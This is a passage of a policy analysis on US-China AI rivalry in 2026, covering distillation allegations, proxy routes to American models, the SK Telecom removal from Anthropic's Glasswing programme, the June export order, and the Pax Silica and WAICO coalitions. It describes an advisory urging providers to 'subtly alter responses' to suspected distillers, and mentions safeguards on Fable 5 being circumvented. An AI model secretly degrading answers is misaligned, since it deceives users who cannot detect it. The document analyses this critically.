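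This arrangement is fairly secure. The partner's questions go to an American operator under American law, and the Chinese developer can neither read them nor switch off the service. The model may still be easy to hijack, and it keeps any biases that came with the weights. Moonshot also keeps some commercial control, because it requires any company that serves its Kimi K3 model and sells more than $20 million a year to negotiate terms with it.

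Feldgoise and colleagues raise a different objection, that American infrastructure is helping Chinese models spread even though the American government wants foreign customers to choose American ones. They are right that the policy is inconsistent. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips limits the computing that Chinese companies can rent to train models, but it doesn't stop an American company from serving a finished Chinese model to a hospital in Brazil. A ban on such services would be hard to justify to the hospital as a security measure, because it might use an app that runs in China instead.

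### How distillation works

Chinese developers also use American models for distillation. They put many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and train a weaker one, the student, on the best answers. The technique is common everywhere and is not illegal in itself. Distillation can't reproduce everything the teacher does, but it saves the student's developers much of the cost of finding out what a good answer looks like. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer explained that the technique is appealing because a team pays once for the answer to a hard question and can train on it many times.

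Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, a tiny amount of data for a large model, to further train a version of Qwen. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

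OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, so a developer who does this without permission breaks a contract. American officials are also concerned about military use. Chinese military researchers have trained domestic defence systems on answers from the two companies' models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

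### The September 2026 advisory

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). On 8 September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), alleged in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work.

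The agencies gave long lists of models and described methods, but they published no account records or data that an outsider could check. They also wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but that list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the error suggests haste. The list for Moonshot includes a version of gpt-oss, whose licence lets anyone reuse it.

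DeepSeek has reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of answers distilled from American models can't have replaced that stage. They could have mattered a great deal in the later stages, where developers use much smaller sets of good examples to teach a model to reason and follow instructions. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chan, whose testimony called the campaigns serious and worth preventing, also said that distillation improves a model only up to a point and that Chinese laboratories had published real innovations. The evidence favours the view that distillation helped but was one factor among several, and the agencies have not shown enough to justify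 calling it the "critical core".

Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded to the July accusation by joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The dates rule out training the whole model on Fable's answers, but not a last round of fine-tuning, which can take days. Other experts in Shen's article argued, in effect, that there was nothing to steal because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

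China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and in September it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Chan Ho-him (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, that the foreign ministry urged Washington to stop making what it called unfounded accusations and that its spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance. Chinese officials took a slightly softer position in private talks in Chengdu in July, telling the Americans they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitment.

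The charge of a double standard has some force, since American start-ups build on Qwen and Chinese developers publish their weights partly so that others will learn from them. But studying a model that its owner gave away is different from using false accounts to get round the terms of one that its owner sells. The Chinese replies don't address the alleged use of proxies.

### How a partner's account becomes a route

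American AI companies don't offer their services in China, so Chinese developers who want answers from Claude or GPT have to go through someone else. The three agencies described several ways of doing this. Developers use cloud companies, or aggregators that combine many models in one service and strip out information about the user. They buy access from "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that forward requests from permitted countries. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When the American provider blocks one path, software automatically switches to another.

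A partner may be part of such a chain without bad intent. A software company in an allied country might resell access to a hosted model to hundreds of small customers, one of which fronts for a laboratory in Shanghai. A university might issue logins to visiting researchers, or a thief might steal an employee's key. The provider would see traffic from a trusted customer, and perhaps only the volume or pattern of the questions would look odd. In 2026 the State Department instructed its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments, according to TechRadar, so partners will probably hear more about who uses their accounts. The risk has little to do with equipment, since a partner that had removed every Huawei router could still be used this way if it controlled its logins poorly.

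The agencies also advised American companies to watch for unusual volume and, when they suspect distillation, to "subtly alter responses" so that the answers are less useful as training data. Partners may find this alarming. Heavy use by a new account is one of the warning signs, but an allied tax office that starts to process a backlog of documents would look much the same. If the provider misjudged it, the office would receive slightly wrong answers and have no way of knowing. Providers can instead refuse openly or warn government customers. A provider that keeps the right to degrade answers secretly gives partners a sound reason to prefer a weaker model that they run themselves.

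### China's own export controls

China may soon limit the supply of its models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restrict AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It also covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. It doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed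 technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

The Chinese government gave reasons that American officials would recognise, such as the danger of others using these tools against critical infrastructure and defence industries. The draft's exemptions could be awkward for partners, though. If Beijing restricted a strong model, a foreign ministry might still be able to use it on Chinese servers but not install it on its own machines. The draft would then allow the kind of access that allied governments banned in 2025 and block the kind that keeps their data at home.

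Chinese developers are already holding back some capability. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said that it had removed material on hacking from the training data and that it aimed not to publish weights that would push cyber capability beyond what already existed. It still planned to release the weights by early November. Its previous model, K3, was already well behind the top American models, scoring 32.2 per cent in the British and American cyber tests of July 2026 against their average of 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark for writing attacks as a measure of whether a model could turn a known vulnerability into a working break-in. A partner that wants a model to help defend its networks would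 therefore lose more by choosing a Chinese one than a partner that wants help with paperwork.

In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. If he is right, partners will be left with the copies they already have, which will soon be outdated because new models arrive every few months. A government that adopted Qwen in case the United States cut off its access to American models would then need a licence from Beijing to use the newest versions.

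## SK Telecom and the June 2026 order on hosted models

Washington had already put such a limit on American models with its order of 12 June 2026. The order lasted 18 days and led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Shortly before the order, the White House had asked Anthropic to remove one customer, SK Telecom, over suspected ties to China. Unnamed officials have connected the request to the order, but the evidence behind each was quite different.

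### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided not to sell it to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own code before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Members could use the model only as a hosted service, through Anthropic or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

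On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. By then the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new members could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that they included Samsung and NATO. SK Telecom joined in the same round, as did SK hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same Korean conglomerate, SK Group.

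SK Telecom was an obvious candidate for such a programme. In 2025 it admitted that hackers had stolen SIM-card data on more than 20 million subscribers. They used malware that security researchers associate with Chinese state-backed groups, although its source code has leaked and others can use it. The breach was a good reason to help the company find its security flaws, but it could also have made officials nervous about giving the company a powerful hacking tool. No published account mentions the breach as a reason for what followed.

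### The removal of SK Telecom

Almost everything known about the removal comes from anonymous sources in reports by the Washington Post and WIRED. The Post relied on two White House officials. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Post's report, *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organisations, then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One of the 50 was apparently a South Korean telecoms company that officials believed had ties to China.

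Other summaries of the Post report disagree about what the list was for. Gizmodo describes organisations that Anthropic planned to add, while Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, describes organisations that already had early access. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* says Anthropic submitted the list for government approval. Officials had some reason to feel misled if Anthropic had asked for approval and then revealed 50 names it had left out. They had much less reason if it was only keeping them informed, because no rule then required it to clear its customers with the government.

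WIRED later identified the company as SK Telecom. According to its report, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, the White House asked Anthropic shortly after the June expansion to revoke SK Telecom's access. Anthropic complied immediately, and nobody threatened export controls at that point.

The size of SK Telecom's business in China is much better documented, because the company publishes it. Tom's Hardware, citing the annual report, puts SK Telecom's 2024 revenue in China at about $1.9 million and its staff there at seven. SK Telecom's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives total revenue of 17.9 trillion won, or roughly $13 billion, so China brought in about one dollar in every 7,000. The ties were once closer. SK Telecom formed a joint venture, UNISK, with the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2004, and it later held about 6.6 per cent of China Unicom itself, a stake it sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion.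 It still has an interest in UNISK worth about $17 million.

South Korea's three big operators all denied any connection with the affair before WIRED named SK Telecom. The company then told a Korean newspaper that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts" and that it had no ties to China. The denial of ties is too broad, since the company's annual report lists a holding company in Beijing. SK Telecom may have meant that it had no ties to the Chinese state, and nobody has published evidence of such ties.

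It is also unclear what officials thought had happened. The first report, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That could mean that a Chinese organisation had got in through someone's account, or merely that a legitimate member had business in China. The later reports describe only a member with business in China, and none mentions a Chinese user, a stolen login or a suspicious request.

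SK Group's interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy are a more serious matter than seven employees, but they don't explain why SK Telecom was singled out. SK hynix makes a large share of its memory chips in Wuxi, China, and Samsung has a big chip plant in Xi'an. Both received Mythos in the same expansion, and none of these reports mentions an objection to either. Apple, a launch partner, assembles most of its iPhones in China. Officials may have had a secret reason, but if so, Anthropic doesn't seem to have found it convincing. On 17 June it opened an office in Seoul, signed a memorandum with the South Korean science ministry and named SK Telecom among its local partners.

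### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against use in hacking, to the public, but released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted Glasswing members. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then told officials that its researchers had got around some of Fable's safeguards. The government considered this weakness serious, while Anthropic considered it minor.

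At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans as well.

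Some of the earliest Glasswing members kept access to Mythos Preview, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Lutnick's letter named only the two newer models. If WIRED's dates are right, Mythos Preview was probably the version that SK Telecom had used. In that case, the order did not cover the model that had caused the worry about China, but it stopped a public product with much stronger safeguards.

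Allied governments soon asked for access. The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, three days after the order, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked President Trump for an exemption, but Trump refused. President Macron met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss Europe's future access to their best models. Britain had a particular grievance because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the ban covered the institute's staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

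Americans objected too. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). More than 80 cyber security executives and experts had already signed an open letter asking him to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). A French engineer could now use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at a French one. Lutnick wrote that his department had considered the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place. OpenAI released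 GPT-5.6 the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale around the world the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter mentioned Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government testers will get earlier access to future models. None of these published commitments covers customers' ties to China or who may join Glasswing, so the negotiations were apparently not about whatever had worried officials about SK Telecom.

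### Whether an answer from a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which can privately tell a company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. It has regularly used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, and public rules have often followed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national.

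The order was lawful only if the models counted as controlled technology. Lutnick relied partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that earlier controls covered a model's weights, not the model as such. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say which item he meant.

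Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers a way to fill that gap. The regulations already cover equipment and software for cyber attacks, so an answer that explains how to build an attack might be controlled technology too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not refer to particular answers. This is a fair reading of the letter, but the government could write a new one that covers particular answers.

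The order also depended on use of a model over the internet counting as an export. BIS had decided otherwise in its 2009 opinion on rented computing power, and it kept to that view in 2011 and 2014. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that it thought the law did not already cover it. For foreigners inside the United States, the rules on deemed exports require a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. By that standard, Fable releases no technology when it answers a question.

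The government's best reply is that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can do this with effort, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic's foreign customers in the United States more than those abroad, because the exception doesn't cover object code sent to other countries. For customers abroad, the older opinions on remote access provide the stronger argument.

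Restricting access to the weights is much easier to defend, because an Anthropic engineer who works directly with them receives the technology. The order was therefore probably strongest legally where it applied to such employees. Rozenshtein notes that applying it to them could have barred some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick's other legal ground was the risk of diversion to military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for a licence requirement covering every country. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". The definition of a foreign person also fits the stated worry poorly, because it classifies companies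 by where they are incorporated. A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary counts as American, though its Chinese staff might not, while a British water company counts as foreign.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later, before any court had settled the legal questions. The November rule on rented computing controls the chips instead. That is legally safer than treating each use of a service as an export, but the rule can't reach a model that an American company runs on its own servers in the United States.

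The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only with physical goods, whose serial numbers inspectors can check on site. That overlooks a provider's control over access to a model it hosts, although the provider can't readily check a user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal nationality checks, which very few online services have ever made.

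### The companies' own rules

American developers had their own rules about China long before June. Under a rule based only on location, a Chinese company can open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025 by barring any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it doesn't serve, wherever the organisation itself operates. If a Beijing company owns a Hong Kong holding company that owns 60 per cent of a Singaporean software firm, the software firm can't be a customer. Anthropic cited China's intelligence laws and the likelihood that such companies would use its models to improve competing ones.

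OpenAI has relied more on location. It publishes a list of the countries it serves, and in 2024 it began blocking developers' traffic from countries not on the list, including China. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud regions outside the country. Cloud companies sell the same models under their own contracts, so an AI company's rule has little effect unless they apply it too.

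SK Telecom easily passes Anthropic's ownership test because SK Group is Korean. The test covers who owns the customer, while the reported concern was about what the customer's parent owns in China. Beijing can put pressure on a company that earns money in China even if it has no Chinese shareholders, so officials were right that an ownership test misses this risk. But a test for Chinese business interests would catch Samsung, Volkswagen, Apple and most other large manufacturers, so it would need a threshold, and the White House has never published one.

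### Foreign access after the order

Foreign users got the public model back well before many foreign defenders got the restricted one. When the controls ended, only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. At least one foreign government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, was using Mythos 5 within weeks. The institute described its July testing of the model in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

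Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November. It declined in June to name the organisations it was adding, so outsiders can't easily tell how many foreign members now have a Mythos model, or whether SK Telecom is one of them. Because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, a Korean or French company that builds its software security around Mythos can still lose it suddenly, and there are no published criteria for when that might happen.

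### How well the evidence fitted

Removing SK Telecom was a defensible precaution on thin evidence. The reports contain no sign that a rival could have observed or interfered with the model through Chinese equipment, and the Korean operator best known for using Huawei is a competitor, LG Uplus. A more realistic danger was that someone in SK Group would use an SK Telecom login on behalf of an affiliate in China, or pass on the flaws that Mythos found in widely used products. Anthropic could have reduced this danger by limiting access to named staff in Korea and monitoring their requests. The strongest ground for the decision is political leverage, because Beijing could threaten the group's factories in China, but that applies more strongly to SK hynix.

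To its credit, the White House took a narrow, quick step that was easy to reverse. It asked for one account to be closed and did not demand that SK Group sell anything. The main fault was that SK Telecom learned of the suspicion from anonymous remarks in the press and had no way to answer it. The step hurt an operator that had recently suffered one of South Korea's worst data breaches and was trying to secure a network that millions of people use.

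The worldwide order fitted its evidence much less well. If officials feared that China would get Mythos through a partner, they had already used a request to deal with the one partner they suspected. If they feared foreign military intelligence, a ban on Chinese and Russian users would have addressed that, and Anthropic didn't serve China anyway. If they feared that people would misuse Fable by exploiting a weakness in its safeguards, nationality was irrelevant, since an American criminal could have done the same. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report.

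David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the best defence of the order. He said officials had asked Anthropic to deal with the weakness and its chief executive refused, so the officials reluctantly used export controls. Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before the launch. Officials may also have seen secret evidence. A government that isn't sure how dangerous a model is can reasonably stop it first and relax the rules later, as this one did within weeks.

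But a pause of that kind should apply to everyone. Officials seem to have chosen a ban on foreigners because export law was the tool they had, and Phillips-Robins objected that export law is not "a roving license to ban unsafe products". The shutdown treated Americans and foreigners alike only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. If it could have, unknown users in the United States would have kept Fable while NATO lost Mythos 5.

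## Rival AI coalitions and the demand to choose, 2026

On 25 June 2026, thirteen days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, American officials held a summit in Washington to persuade other countries to build on American AI. That week they announced that 35 countries had signed a statement about developing AI together, although no one could use Fable 5 at the time. By August the State Department had drafted a letter warning the same 35 countries that they might have to stay out of a rival Chinese organisation, which one of them, Kazakhstan, had already joined.

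### What Pax Silica asks and offers

The statement came from Pax Silica, a group that the State Department set up in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a technology think tank in Washington, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Emirates and India joined early in 2026, Germany and the European Union in June, and by August the group's declaration had 25 signatories. Most founders control something the AI industry can't easily do without, such as Japan's chemicals and optics, but CEPA's *Pax Silica* argues that the criteria for joining are unclear and the commitments vague.

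The declaration is not binding. Its signatories intend to cooperate on investment security, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology from undue access or control. Two versions of the text differ on networks. In the December version, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed in full, the signatories sought to deploy "only trusted information networks", free from the control of countries of concern. The copy on the Lithuanian government's website, *Pax Silica Declaration*, omits the word "only" and every reference to countries of concern. This copy is presumably later, and the change probably made signing easier for countries such as Germany, whose operators still run Huawei base stations. Neither version names China or forbids members to join other groups.

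In return, members "will endeavor to provide access" to the whole technology stack for trusted partners. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that this promise came with no licensing requirements, and called it a reversal from the Diffusion Framework. Ordinary export controls still apply. Singapore, a founding member, signed a further Pax Silica declaration on 15 November, the same month the Commerce Department issued its rule requiring licences for advanced chips going there.

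Pax Silica's funding is modest and hard to trace. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, though the official listing estimated the programme's total funding at zero. IANS' *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) also describes a platform called Pax Pass, meant to ease the movement of high-value AI goods, and a training school with Stanford University. Most members mainly want a reliable supply of chips and frontier models, but the declaration gives them no legal claim to either.

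The June statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is separate and more general. Its signatories say they want an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty, the effort by countries to build their own AI infrastructure, "synchronized mediocrity". That same week the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU, having just adopted a package of measures to strengthen European technological sovereignty. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) explains that working with partners would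 help to achieve that sovereignty, so the Commission and Helberg agreed on the text but disagreed about its purpose.

### What China's organisation asks and offers

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, as an essay for the Carnegie Endowment recounts. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and all five Central Asian states, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). WAICO is a formal intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, whereas Pax Silica rests on a declaration.

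Its members' obligations are still vague. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) examined Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement, which lists the organisation's aims as civilian cooperation, narrower technological gaps and common approaches to governance, standards and safety. The summary mentions no commitments on sharing data, providing computing power, buying equipment or handling controlled technology, which suggests that members don't have to install Huawei servers.

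Beijing offers members wider access to AI, including open models, as well as training and a larger part in writing international rules. Its argument is strong because most countries have no frontier developer or chip industry, and they had no say when the United States sorted them into groups in 2025 or cut off Anthropic's models in 2026. According to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*, President Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and objected to stretching the idea of national security too far. A minister in Brazil or Indonesia can agree with both points without trusting China.

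WAICO offers countries less than China's argument for it suggests. Chinese companies already publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a country doesn't need to join WAICO to get them. Beijing also uses other countries' dependence as leverage, as its rare-earth licensing showed.

In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's state-run Science and Technology Daily accused Pax Silica's members of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The group had grown from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, so "small" is hard to defend, but the charge of exclusivity was much better supported by then because of the letter.

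### The draft letter

Reuters reported on 14 August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. According to The Times of Central Asia, the undated draft warned that taking part in Pax Silica could be incompatible with belonging to competing initiatives. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) quotes the warning as "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An American official told Reuters that the aim was to keep American and Chinese technology further apart, and the report singled out Kazakhstan's double membership as a concern.

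It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. The Times of Central Asia reported on 10 September that there was no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand or that Washington had formally required it to choose. Kazakhstan still belonged to both bodies on 22 October, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* from RUSI, a British defence institute. The leak may still have served some of the letter's purpose, since it showed 35 governments what Washington was considering without committing Washington to punish anyone.

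Nearly all of those governments had no WAICO membership to give up, because Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) attributes the small overlap to the two groups recruiting from different levels of the same supply chain. For the other governments, the warning could only discourage them from joining WAICO later. That is much easier than making a member leave, since a departing member risks losing signed deals and offending its host in Shanghai.

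### Kazakhstan joins both

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its government hopes AI will modernise the economy and become an export industry. In September 2025 it created a ministry for AI under a deputy prime minister. But Kazakhstan makes none of the core technology, so it has to get the technology from abroad.

American suppliers provide the most important part of Kazakhstan's AI technology. RUSI reports that both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the first could not launch until it had an American export licence. The two leading Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published. In June 2026 the government and the national telephone company signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The AI minister says the site will hold 100,000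 processors, with a planned investment of $10 billion.

In July, while President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was in Shanghai, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. Such totals usually shrink once companies start spending. But some of the projects are with Huawei, and others are at Ekibastuz, where Firebird plans to install Nvidia chips. The Times of Central Asia doesn't specify what the Chinese companies would do there. Laying concrete or power lines would pose little danger to American technology, but supplying the network that connects the chips would raise the same problem that held up the Emirates' F-35s, with the two suppliers' equipment much closer together.

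Kazakhstan has dealt with its neighbours like this since the 1990s, under a policy it calls "multivector". The Belfer Center (2026) describes its current policy as "double-hedging", in which it leans towards China to protect itself from Russia, and towards Turkey, Europe, the United States, the Gulf states and others to protect itself from both. Kazakhstan would have been conspicuous if it had stayed out of a Chinese organisation that Russia and the other four Central Asian states had joined.

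Kazakhstan also has uranium to trade. It produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium American nuclear power stations received, second only to Canada. Helberg seemed to allow for this in January, before WAICO existed. Asked about countries such as Kazakhstan with close ties to China, he distinguished minerals from semiconductor manufacturing and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity".

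Kazakhstan kept working with China on AI after the leak. Tokayev had already stood at Xi's right in the Shanghai photograph, three weeks after his minister signed the American declaration, so Beijing evidently didn't mind Kazakhstan belonging to both groups. He had also proposed Astana, the Kazakh capital, as WAICO's regional centre, according to ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*. Four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research. Tokayev then told China's state news agency that AI must not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure", though nobody has shown that he was responding to the letter.

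The American projects also continued. On 2 October Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, and the minister plans to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. Ten governments signed the further Pax Silica declaration in November. Kazakhstan was not among them, but neither were Germany and most other members, so its absence doesn't look like a punishment. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told The Times of Central Asia that his country was unlikely to abandon cooperation with China on AI, and that much would depend on how far Washington was prepared to go.

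Uzbekistan joined only WAICO, but an aide to its president said it wanted technology from both countries. American companies had the best chips and models, he said, while China had much cheaper open models, "and we would like to have access to both" (Eurasianet, *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat*, 2026).

### Hedging and the power of hubs

Political scientists call this behaviour hedging. In an influential 2008 definition, the Malaysian scholar Cheng-Chwee Kuik described a state that faces high stakes and great uncertainty, and so pursues several policies meant to offset one another's effects. A hedging state doesn't ally against the stronger power or simply fall in behind it. It accepts that neither side will fully trust it, in exchange for some protection whichever side prevails.

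Governments avoid choosing between the American and Chinese AI coalitions partly because they fear backing the loser. Hudson Institute's *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia* argues that a country also loses much of its ability to bargain for future gains once it has chosen. The paper, from an American think tank critical of China, adds that Southeast Asian governments hedge against American demands as well as Chinese ones.

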